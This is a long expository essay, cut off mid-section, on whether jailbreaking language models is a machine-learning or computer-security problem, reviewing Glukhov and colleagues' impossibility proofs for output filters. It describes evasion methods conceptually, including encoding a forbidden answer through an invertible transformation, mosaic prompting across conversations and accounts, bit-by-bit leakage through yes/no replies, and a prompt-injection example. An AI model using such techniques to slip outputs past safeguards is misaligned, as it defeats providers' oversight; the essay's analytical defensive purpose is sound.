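# Is Jailbreaking a Machine-Learning Problem or a Computer-Security Problem?

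## What a jailbreak is, and what the two framings claim

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it is given. Companies offer these models to the public as chat assistants and try to stop them from producing certain outputs, such as working malware or instructions for a violent crime. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce one of these outputs anyway.

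Some researchers see jailbreaking as a machine-learning problem, in which a model or detector makes a mistake and better training will make such mistakes rarer. Others see it as a problem for computer security, a field that has studied threats from users of shared computers since the early 1970s. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue for the security view in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*

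### How providers restrict a model

Providers rely mainly on refusal training and filters. Refusal training changes the model itself. After training the model on general text, the provider trains it further on examples of good answers, or has people compare answers and rewards the model for the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For requests the provider wants declined, the good answer is a refusal. The model has no separate written rule for when to refuse, and its refusals come from the same parameters as its other answers.

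A filter is a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that passes or blocks text. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a reworked version of the 2023 argument, cite two examples: OpenAI's moderation model, trained to recognise 11 undesirable aspects of text, and NeMo-Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses an additional language model to judge inputs and outputs. The types of defence have changed little since then. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list external classifiers alongside training against known attacks, training against disturbances of the model's internal state, and random changes to the input before the model processes it.

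The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in data that the model reads for the user. For example, a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain a line telling the assistant to send the user's calendar to a stranger. Early papers mixed up the two terms, and Glukhov and colleagues remark that work on getting round a model's restrictions was often called "prompt injection".

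The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters for defence. In prompt injection, the user and the provider want the same thing. Rando and colleagues point out that success is also often easy to see, for example when an unauthorised email is sent. In a jailbreak, the provider distrusts the user who gives the instructions. Success then depends on whether the resulting text is "harmful", a term that has no formal definition.

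### Censorship, defined

Glukhov and colleagues use "censorship" as a technical term, with no political sense, for any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Let Σ be the alphabet of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model handles) and Σ* the set of all strings that anyone could build from them. The provider's constraints pick out a subset P of permissible strings. A censorship mechanism is then a function

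$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\in P\\ x' & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } x'\in P.$$

The mechanism leaves permitted strings unchanged and replaces any other string with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". The set P of permitted strings can differ between inputs and outputs.

The definition is narrower than it looks. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues consider only mechanisms outside the model, which excludes refusal training. They also exclude methods that inspect the model's internal activity, because they think permissibility depends on what a string contains, and internal signals are at best a proxy for that. And f takes a single string, without information about who asked or what that person asked earlier.

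The definition also assumes that f identifies the members of P without error, but every trained filter relies on an approximation, P̂. The filter therefore lets through prohibited texts that are in P̂ but outside P, and blocks harmless texts that are in P but outside P̂. Machine learning is good at reducing both kinds of error on typical text, but it is less clear whether it can eliminate the first kind on text chosen by an attacker.

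A constraint can restrict what a string means (semantic) or how it is written (syntactic). Suppose a bookshop's assistant must not spoil a detective novel in which the gardener is the murderer. A semantic rule would be "no reply reveals who the murderer is", and a syntactic rule would be "no reply contains the word *gardener*". A few lines of code can check the syntactic rule on any reply with certainty, but that rule also blocks a reply about a professional gardener pruning roses, and it allows "the man who trimmed the hedges did it". The semantic rule blocks exactly the replies the bookshop wants blocked, but to apply it a program has to work out what a reply would tell a reader.

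Providers mostly want semantic rules and use language models to apply them. The 2023 paper challenges this practice with proofs meant to show that no mechanism can apply such rules reliably. Glukhov and colleagues also discuss using a very strict syntactic rule instead, under which the assistant may only return sentences from a pre-approved list. This would remove most of what makes the assistant useful.

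In *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, a plain-language summary of the work, Shumailov (2023) suggests that harmfulness may depend more on what someone intends to do with information than on its content. If so, the same string belongs in P for one reader but not for another, and no set of strings captures what the provider wants. A better filter would not solve this problem, because its only input is the string.

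### The machine-learning framing

A designer who adopts the machine-learning framing accepts that P̂ is an approximation and tries to improve it. She collects examples of permitted and prohibited text, trains a model or a filter on some of them, and uses the rest to measure how often prohibited requests get through and how often the system refuses harmless ones. She adds the failures she finds to the next round of training, and she counts it as progress when both error rates fall.

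This framing's picture of an attack comes largely from image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Given a classifier c, an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that c(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered image was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". A fairly large share of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so an attacker may not need the exact model under attack.

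One comparison in that paper shows why security people distrust average error rates. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero, so its accuracy under random noise gave almost no indication of how it would perform under attack.

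They also tried the remedy that machine learning naturally suggests, which is to put the adversarial examples into the training data. On a small digit-recognition network this brought the error on ordinary test images below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard training penalty alone. (That is a gain in ordinary accuracy. It does not measure resistance to a fresh attack.)

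To make robustness into something they could measure, researchers then limited the attacker. In a common version of the rule, no pixel may change by more than 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of a digital image:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon,\qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

The reasoning is that a change this small leaves the content of the picture alone. The correct label therefore stays the same, and any change in the classifier's answer is an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a standard measure built on such a bound:

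$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(c(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here y is the correct label, D is the chosen measure of distance between two images, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The formula averages, over all images, the highest loss the attacker can cause within the bound. Carlini and colleagues admit that the bound is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defend it because it makes claims testable, and because a system that fails against this weak attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one.

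Even the bounded problem remains largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues (2026), and theorists are still establishing how widespread the weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Jailbreaks have no obvious counterpart to the bound. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the right answer changes along with the picture. A prohibited answer stays prohibited whatever prompt led to it, so the attacker can type anything. Researchers therefore lose the bound that let them state the problem precisely, and they have a much harder time evaluating defences for language models.

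### The security framing

The security framing goes back to around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing protection surrounded the machine with physical and procedural barriers and cleared everyone inside to the highest level, so that in theory no insider was a threat, but sharing ended that arrangement. Writing for an expert panel, Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the attacker could now be a legitimate user who submits his own programs to take control of the system. He called this attacker the malicious user.

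This closely resembles a chat assistant, whose provider gives strangers access to a shared system that treats any text they send as instructions.

Anderson blamed the weakness of existing systems on designers who had assumed a benign environment, in which violations happen by accident. He thought retrofitting was unlikely to make such a system secure. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to expose its flaws, had succeeded in every case he knew of, but he argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. His argument is also an objection to treating a low attack success rate as proof of safety.

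The Air Force work produced the reference monitor, a small component that checks every access, that nobody can bypass or tamper with, and that is simple enough for people to verify. It enforces access control, meaning rules that decide which subject may perform which operation on which object. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes subjects as users or processes, operations as actions like reading and writing, and objects as things like files. If the rules do not let Alice read the payroll file, the monitor looks this up and refuses her request, however she words it.

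*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for this kind of protection. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* counts eight of them, including economy of mechanism (a simpler design is easier to test and validate) and fail-safe defaults (the system denies access unless a rule grants it).

A designer who takes this view starts with a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and can do, and what would count as success. She assumes that an attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. She limits what each party can do, so that tricking the model gains the attacker little, and she decides in advance what happens when a safeguard fails. Glukhov and colleagues argue that computer security often deals with problems that cannot be solved outright. Their example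 is malware detection, where nobody can reliably determine what a program will do, and they name access control and user monitoring as standard ways to reduce the risk.

### Where the disagreement lies

Machine-learning researchers have long studied attackers as well as average performance. Work on spam filtering came before the work on images, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes. Spammers are adaptive attackers who misspell the words that give them away and add words typical of honest mail. Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013) that researchers had already adapted ideas from security engineering and cryptography. Biggio and colleagues specified their attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before attacking detectors of malicious PDF files. One version of the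 attacker knew the whole trained model. A weaker version knew only the type of classifier and how it represented files, and had to build a substitute from similar data.

Carlini and colleagues go further in the same direction. They require a threat model for any defence and adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They also call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. Random tests are poor evidence of this, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, while an adversary searches for it deliberately. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both these guidelines and the 2023 censorship paper, so the two framings do not come from separate groups of researchers.

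The two framings differ on how far a defence may rely on a trained model's judgement. The machine-learning framing allows this if the judgement holds up under strong adaptive tests. Under the security framing, the trained model will sooner or later fail, so anything that must not fail has to rely on a component whose behaviour does not depend on how the attacker phrases a request. Glukhov and colleagues grant that trained detectors can make attacks harder, but object to treating them as the solution.

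The two framings also judge success differently. A filter that misses one disguised request in a thousand has a respectable error rate. But if attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes a thousand of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A security designer would want to know whether anyone notices the hundreds of failed attempts, whether the provider can close the account, and how much harm a single success allows. The error rate doesn't measure any of these, though it does affect how many attempts an attacker is likely to need.

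The two sides therefore propose different remedies. Rando and colleagues are as pessimistic about current defences as anyone on the security side, but for scientific progress they recommend a machine-learning programme with stricter standards, built on formal, well-defined sub-problems that could do for language models what the pixel bound did for images. Glukhov and colleagues would rather restrict what the system around the model permits, and they want guarantees for high-risk cases such as information that threatens national security. They also concede that it is unclear whether the safety community wants guarantees or would settle for empirical demonstrations of safety. The difference matters because error rates are a reasonable guide for a provider who mainly wants fewer bad outputs, but not for one who fears a single leak.

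The security framing also has a difficulty, because a reference monitor can enforce only rules that a program can check. A program can check "Alice may not read the payroll file," but it does not seem able to check "No reply may help anyone commit a crime." Security engineers therefore have to find different rules from the filter's to enforce, about who may use the model, which data and tools it can reach, and what actions its outputs can trigger.

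## 2023: the argument that no filter can reliably judge meaning

The bookshop would like a program that can tell whether any reply gives away the murderer. Glukhov and colleagues argue that nobody can build a perfect program of this kind for rules about meaning in general, however much data and computing power they have. They give two short proofs. The undecidability proof concerns text that describes a computer program and uses classical results about what computers cannot do. The disguise proof concerns a user who asks the model to encode its answer and requires little more than counting. Both proofs establish less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

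### Why no program can judge every other program

"Program" is too loose a word for a proof, so Glukhov and colleagues use Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. It reads the current symbol, writes a new one, moves along the tape and changes its internal state according to a fixed table of rules. This simple machine can carry out any algorithm that a real computer can. Given an input, it may stop and accept, stop and reject, or run forever. The inputs that a machine M accepts form its language, L(M), which the proof uses to represent what M does.

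A yes-or-no question about strings is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every string and always finishes. "Do the brackets in this string balance?" is decidable. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, "Does this program ever stop on this input?", is undecidable. Suppose someone writes a function Halt(P, I) that always gives the right answer for program P and input I. They can then write a program called Paradox, which takes a program P and runs Halt(P, P). Paradox loops forever if the answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Paradox runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts. Halt is therefore wrong about Paradox, so nobody can write a Halt that is always right.

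In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result from stopping to behaviour in general. Take any set ℙ of languages that contains the language of at least one Turing machine and leaves out the language of at least one other. Rice's theorem states that

$$\{\langle M\rangle \mid L(M)\in\mathbb{P}\}\ \text{ is undecidable,}$$

where ⟨M⟩ is the written description of M. If a rule allows some behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can sort every program correctly.

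*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof that a perfect checker of behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can write code, the shop forbids any program that prints the word "gardener", and a checker can apply this rule to every program without error. Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that runs M on w with its output suppressed, then prints "gardener" if that run ends. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops on w. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

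Even a small program can defeat a filter this way. A dozen lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, test whether each is the sum of two primes, and print "gardener" if they find one that isn't. To determine whether the program ever prints "gardener", the filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers only the results that a machine returns, and a harmful program may never return one. It could go on deleting files forever. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, close this gap by proving a version for the sequence of actions that a program performs. Rice's method still works, because the constructed program does nothing visible while it waits for M to stop. (Their report is a preprint, but the proofs are short and use standard techniques.)

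P, the set of strings the provider permits, includes both prose and descriptions of programs. An algorithm can easily tell whether a string is a valid description of a Turing machine. A filter that could decide whether each string is in P could therefore also decide which programs have permitted behaviour, by checking that a string describes a program and then checking whether it is in P. Rice's theorem rules that out, so P is undecidable.

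### How much of a filter's work this covers

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result implies undecidability only for programs. They repeat this in the 2024 version, but in a highlighted box just below, they state that no algorithm can universally determine whether *text* is permissible. This is true in a narrow sense, because text includes programs, and a set is undecidable as a whole if a recognisable part of it is. But a reader could easily take it to mean that filters face the same barrier when they judge ordinary prose, and the proof gives no reason to think so. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a paragraph about how to evade tax. Shumailov goes further in his summary, where he asks whether anyone can keep knowledge about biological and chemical weapons out of the wrong hands and calls such guarantees "theoretically impossible". That may be true, but a theorem about Turing machines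 does not show it.

Later papers make the same jump. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no content filter can always determine whether an output violates a semantic constraint. It also lists the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the objects being judged are programs in a language that can express any computation.

Some rules about meaning are undecidable even though they don't mention programs. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that no filter can block every false sentence of arithmetic and pass every true one. If the sentences can use addition but not multiplication, however, an algorithm can tell true from false. Amer and colleagues also consider a rule against messages that lead a recipient to do something harmful. This rule is undecidable if the recipient carries out any program it is given, exactly and with unlimited time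 and memory. No person does that, and they note that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion". Undecidability therefore depends on the rule, and nobody has shown that the rules providers care about most are undecidable.

Real inputs, outputs and memories are finite, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the undecidability result "does not technically apply" to them. If no output may exceed n tokens, there are finitely many possible outputs, and a table with the right verdict for each is a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues point out that such a table exists for every n. They also prove that no general method can produce the table from n if the policy without a length limit is undecidable, because anyone with that method could judge any string by producing the table for its length and looking the string up. The table's entry for the Goldbach program is either "permitted" or "forbidden",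 but nobody can know which without settling the conjecture.

A limit on how long programs run helps more than a limit on their length. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that if programs finish within a set number of steps and have a limited number of states, an algorithm can settle questions about their behaviour by trying every case. Engineers do this in bounded model checking. But there are soon too many cases to try. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Practical filters estimate instead of trying every case, so finiteness makes a perfect filter possible in principle but not much easier to build.

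### One-sided safety and average error

Amer and colleagues call a filter sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both, which is a stronger requirement than safety. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. This holds even if the filter is itself a language model. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

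Sound filters, however, always exist. A provider could block all code, and no harmful program would get through. A less drastic filter could pass only programs that someone has proved safe. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that Rice's theorem does not stop an algorithm from deciding particular cases, and engineers have verified particular programs, including the kernel (the central part) of an operating system. But they cannot do this for every safe program. Running a program can confirm that it prints "gardener" but not that it never will, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print the word later.

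For an undecidable policy, every sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted strings. The proof takes one line: if a filter wrongly blocked only finitely many, its designer could list them as exceptions and would then have an exact filter. "Infinitely many" sounds worse than it may be, because these could all be strings that no user would ever want. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no minimum on average error. Whatever the pattern of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of them. A filter that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. (To build it, the designer would need the right verdict on every string in the set, so the argument shows only that a low error rate is compatible with the theorem.)

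This reassurance fails if an attacker chooses the outputs. Suppose that a fraction α of uses comes from attackers, that each of these gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and that every success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda .$$

If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, attackers succeed a tenth of the time, and each success costs the provider a million dollars, the provider loses at least $100 per use on average, even if the filter never errs on an honest request. This calculation doesn't depend on undecidability, because it also holds for a rule that a program could check perfectly but the provider's filter checks badly.

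Undecidability itself may be of little use to an attacker. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that unverifiable edge cases exist, and that attackers may be unable to find or exploit them reliably. The Goldbach program would make a poor attack, because its author doesn't know whether it will ever do anything either. A real attacker hides a behaviour he knows about, and Rice's theorem doesn't establish how much computation a filter needs to uncover it.

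### An answer in disguise

The disguise proof works for outputs of limited length, so it avoids the problem with infinity. It starts from the observation that encrypting a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the reader can decrypt it.

Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a requirement that they call the invariance of semantic censorship. Let g be an invertible transformation of strings, meaning that it sends different strings to different strings, so that an inverse g⁻¹ can undo it. Then

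$$x\notin P\ \text{ and the user knows } g^{-1}\ \Longrightarrow\ g(x)\notin P .$$

The 2024 version supports the requirement with the idea from information theory that two quantities carry the same information if a one-to-one mapping connects them.

They also make an assumption about the model. If a user describes a transformation g, the model can work out its plain answer x and output g(x) instead. Write Σⁿ for the set of all strings of at most n tokens. The theorem then states that if the user may know an inverse that the provider doesn't, there are only two possibilities:

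$$P=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n .$$

Either the provider permits nothing, or it permits everything.

An example with four strings is enough to show why. Suppose a filter checks only the model's output, permitting strings A and B and forbidding C and D, and the user has told the model to swap A with C and B with D before it answers.

| The model's plain answer | What the filter sees | What a filter permitting A and B does | What the user would recover |
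|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | blocks | A |
| B | D | blocks | B |
| C | A | passes | C |
| D | B | passes | D |

The filter is wrong in every row. It would have been right every time without the swap, but it cannot distinguish the two situations because it receives the same four strings in both. C is forbidden, and A may be a disguised C that the user can recover by undoing the swap, so the invariance requirement means A must be forbidden too. The same goes for B. That leaves P empty, which contradicts the starting assumption that A and B are permitted. The only other way to satisfy the requirement is to permit all four strings, since then no string can stand for a forbidden one.

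The general proof works the same way. Suppose that P, the set of permitted strings, contains some strings but not all. Choose a group p of permitted strings and a group p′ of forbidden ones of equal size. Because the sizes match, some one-to-one mapping g sends p′ onto p, and the model can apply it. Any output in p might then be g(y) for some forbidden y. By invariance that output is forbidden, yet it belongs to P, which is a contradiction. Groups of one string each are enough, because g can swap any permitted string with a forbidden one.

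### What the disguise proof needs

Under invariance, g(x) is forbidden if the user knows how to undo g. The theorem assumes the user has this knowledge whenever they may have it, so the filter must block everything that *could* be a disguise. This is a reasonable standard for someone who will not tolerate a single leak. Invariance also makes "permitted" depend on what the recipient knows, while P is a fixed set of strings. Amer and colleagues use this difference to explain an apparent conflict with their own result that an exact filter always exists for outputs of limited length. A filter can perfectly enforce the policy "never output C or D", but it will still pass A to a user who reads A as C.

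The swap also requires the user to know C already, in order to say that it should trade places with A. Someone who can write out a forbidden text has little need to ask for it, though he would still learn that C is the model's answer, which may be useful if C is one of several candidates. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually do not know the permitted outputs and would have to rely on a transformation that works without that knowledge. The output of such a transformation is unlikely to resemble an ordinary permitted reply, so a filter could refuse whatever it cannot read, although it would also block some legitimate material such as compressed data. Glukhov and colleagues recommend a short list of pre-approved replies for a similar reason, since an encoded answer is extremely unlikely to match any reply on the list.

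The proof assumes that the model can transform its output as the user asks. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic and might get a transformation wrong, though a model with a tool for running code could manage it. By 2024 they thought that GPT-4 was already impressive at such tasks without tools. The assumption therefore becomes more realistic as models improve. Shumailov points out that people had tended to expect more capable and helpful models to be more harmless too, whereas here better instruction-following makes the output harder to police. The model must also comply with the request. If refusal training works and the plain answer x is "I can't help with that", then encoding x gives the user an encoded refusal. The proof doesn't address how often this happens, because it concerns filters outside the model.

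The theorem's most practical limitation is that it assumes the filter checks only the output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not apply to what they call global censorship, in which the filter checks the user's messages and the model's replies together. In the example with four strings, such a filter could use the request to swap A with C to detect that an output of A gives the user C. If there were no swap request, it could let A through.

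They reply that filters which read the whole exchange still face undecidability, because a user can describe the transformation as a program, and that such filters remain open to mosaic prompting (combining answers that are each permitted). The point about undecidability seems weak here because the model has just carried out the transformation in a finite number of steps, so a filter with the same information and computing power could in principle retrace them. A filter much weaker than the model might not be able to, and later cryptographic proofs address that case. The theorem still gives designers a clear reason not to judge replies without the requests that led to them.

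### Viruses as a precedent

Malware detection, the precedent that Glukhov and colleagues cite, has its own impossibility proof. Cohen showed in 1987, as Amer and colleagues recount, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a virus. The contradiction is much like the one in the halting problem, since a program could run the detector on itself and spread only if the detector classifies it as clean. Real malware is also hard to detect for the more ordinary reason that its writers work to evade existing detectors.

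The precedent weakens a strong reading of the censorship argument. People have kept using virus scanners in the decades since Cohen's proof, because a scanner that catches much of the malware in circulation is useful even though nobody can build a perfect one. They also rely on operating systems that restrict what a program can access, and on backups that limit the damage when malware gets through. Some malware scanners are trained classifiers, like the detectors of malicious PDF files that Biggio and colleagues attacked. Security engineers have therefore long used machine learning as one part of a larger system, expecting it to fail occasionally.

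Software verification followed a similar course. No algorithm can check every program, so engineers gave up some generality. Amer and colleagues mention checking systems with finitely many states, requiring a proof with each program, and abstract interpretation, which never misses the kind of fault it looks for but raises false alarms. Each method gives guarantees for the cases it covers.

Jailbreaks differ from viruses in a way that supports Glukhov and colleagues' argument. The maker of a virus scanner can study a new virus after it reaches its first victims and then send everyone an update, so an early miss is often tolerable. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions that work, the developer can't take them back with an update. Imperfect detection is less useful when a single leak does most of the harm, and Glukhov and colleagues want guarantees for those cases.

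### From "no guarantee" to "a security problem"

The abstract of the 2023 paper concludes that censorship "should be treated as a security problem", but the proofs do not establish this on their own. They apply to every computable function f, including a trained classifier, a list of banned words and a program that a security engineer writes by hand. A security engineer who tries to determine with certainty what a string means by inspecting it therefore fails for the same reason as a machine-learning researcher.

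The proofs also don't refute a designer who wants fewer errors, since she already accepts that P̂, the set her filter lets through, differs from P. Glukhov and colleagues' conclusion requires a further premise, that machine-learning researchers expect to solve the problem while security engineers are used to managing problems they cannot solve. There is some truth in this as a description of professional habits, but it is a claim about people that no theorem supports.

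Other writers have drawn different advice from Rice's theorem, all of it compatible with the theorem. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use it to show that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial requirement on its outputs. They conclude that designers should build the required property into the model's architecture from the start, along with a constraint that makes the model halt. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers replace "the system never outputs X" with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, which comes close to what a good machine-learning evaluation measures. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teachers, concludes only that guarantees about automated content moderation "can never be total".

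The proofs do give a reason to look for guarantees somewhere other than in the content of strings, and computer security offers a specific alternative. Amer and colleagues compare a filter that reads a program in advance with a monitor that watches the program run and can stop it. Given a list of harmful actions, a monitor that halts the program whenever its next action is on the list prevents all of those actions and never interrupts a harmless run. No filter can match this by reading the program's text. In the bookshop's case, the monitor would supervise the printer and step in when "gardener" is about to appear. The Goldbach program then causes no difficulty and can go on checking even numbers indefinitely. The result holds only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. These conditions are close to what security engineers require of a reference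 monitor.

An ordinary jailbreak does not fit this pattern, because the harmful event is the delivery of text to a reader. To prevent it, the monitor would have to decide whether the text is forbidden before releasing it, which is what the filter had to do. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on strings is undecidable, no exact monitor of deliveries exists either. The case for the security framing is therefore much stronger for an assistant that sends emails or runs code than for one that answers questions.

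### The 2024 revision

Glukhov and colleagues reworded their conclusion for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. They dropped the question from the title and published the work as a position paper, *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*. In the new abstract, they no longer declare censorship a security problem. They ask the field to reconsider what censorship is for, and present security as a perspective from which to design methods that can give guarantees. They still object to treating semantic censorship as a machine-learning problem, but they now argue mainly against the hope that semantic censorship can be guaranteed, which their proofs do bear on. They say that neither a more intelligent nor a more robust detector would remove the limits.

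In the revision, Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge more openly that insisting on verifiability may be "overly conservative", because the undecidable edge cases might be hard to exploit. They put more weight on disguised outputs and mosaic prompting, which they think attackers could use reliably. If the safety community settles for empirical demonstrations, they expect the paper to serve as a framework for designing attacks and as background for policy decisions. For those who want guarantees, they suggest identifying the settings where a rule must always hold, restricting the model's ability to follow program-like instructions, and finding bounds on what an attacker can do. Machine-learning researchers like Rando and colleagues also seek such bounds.

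## 2023 to 2024: prohibited knowledge built from permitted answers

Even if the bookshop had a perfect filter, which blocked every reply that revealed the murderer and passed everything else, a reader could still find out who did it. In one conversation she asks who had a key to the greenhouse, and learns that the gardener, the cook and the nephew did. In a second she learns that the cook spent the night in London, and in a third that the nephew had broken both arms. The filter correctly passes all three replies because none of them reveals the murderer on its own, but together they point to the gardener.

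Glukhov and colleagues call this mosaic prompting. Their two proofs show that filters that classify text by meaning must sometimes make mistakes. A mosaic works even if the filter makes none, so a better detector of prohibited text would not prevent it. It also works against rules about form as well as rules about meaning.

### Parts and structure

The argument starts from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and on the meanings of its parts. Glukhov and colleagues write a prohibited string w as

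$$w=S(\{e_1,e_2,\dots,e_n\}),\qquad e_i\in P,$$

where the eᵢ are permitted strings and S is the structure that combines them. In the bookshop, the eᵢ are the three facts, and S is the rule "list the people with keys and cross out anyone who could not have done it". The result w is "the gardener did it".

Every eᵢ belongs to P, so the censorship mechanism f returns each of them unchanged. The other parts are in other conversations and S is in the reader's head, so f has no access to them. A filter on the user's messages has the same difficulty, because a question with a permitted answer is usually a permitted question. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can spread the parts over several accounts or over different publicly available models, and they conclude that nobody can then track the whole. (They credit Isaac Asimov with a precedent. In one of his stories, robots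 that may not harm people each carry out a task that looks innocent to them, and together they poison someone.)

The equation doesn't specify how much S contributes. Every text is an arrangement of letters, and a provider has to permit single letters, so every prohibited text is technically a mosaic. But a user who knows how to arrange the letters already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues concede this and think people would have to assess the practical risk case by case. A provider with a short list of approved replies could in principle check every combination, but 100 replies give more than 75 million sets of five.

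### Two permitted replies

Glukhov and colleagues consider an output filter that permits only two replies, such as "Yes" and "No", to see how strict a filter would have to be. If a user can get the model to base each reply on one bit of a prohibited text, the user can recover the whole text. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each takes 8,000 replies. The murderer's identity takes far fewer, since five yes-or-no answers can identify one person out of 32.

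If an assistant can choose from only m permitted replies, each reply carries at most log₂ m bits. A pre-approved list of 1,000 replies allows just under 10 bits per reply, so sending the same 1,000-character text takes at least 803 replies. Glukhov and colleagues recommended such lists against disguised answers, but a list only limits how much information each reply can carry through this channel. To block the channel completely, the provider would have to permit only one reply, which would make the assistant useless.

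This is a worst case. Like the disguise proof, it requires a model that follows the instructions accurately and doesn't refuse. It also requires an input filter that lets the instructions through. Anyone counting requests could easily spot thousands of nearly identical ones.

The number of requests is something that a defender can influence. *Bits Leaked per Query*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives a lower bound on it. If T is the secret, Z is what the attacker observes in one exchange, and I(Z;T) is the information that Z carries about T, then reducing the chance of error to δ takes at least

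$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. At one bit per query, an attacker who wants to be wrong only once in a thousand times needs at least 10 queries. At a hundredth of a bit, he needs about 1,000.

### Confinement and inference control

Security researchers had faced both problems long before language models. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program process a customer's confidential data without leaking any of it to the program's owner. The program might encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It might also signal through something not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson called this second kind of route a covert channel. The two-reply channel is closer to the bill, since the provider wants the replies to reach the user. Security engineers often cannot close such channels, so they estimate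 how fast information can leak through them and try to reduce that rate to a tolerable level.

Mosaics resemble a problem with statistical databases. Suppose a payroll system gives out totals but never an individual's salary. If someone asks for the total for all ten employees and then for everyone except Alice, the difference is Alice's salary, although both totals are permitted. Defences against this are called inference control. A database can track earlier queries and refuse combinations that would reveal private data, or add noise to its answers.

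The same researchers developed the parallel with privacy in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024). They recall that people first tried to protect personal data by removing names. This failed because unusual combinations of the remaining details, together with outside information, could still identify someone. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, instead limits how much any one person's data can affect the published answers. The researchers want AI safety to make a similar change, from judging each output to limiting what an attacker can learn.

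### Measuring what an attacker learns

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a particular kind of output. For a prompt q with a set of prohibited outputs T_q, the score for an output a is

$$s(q,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } a\in T_q\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

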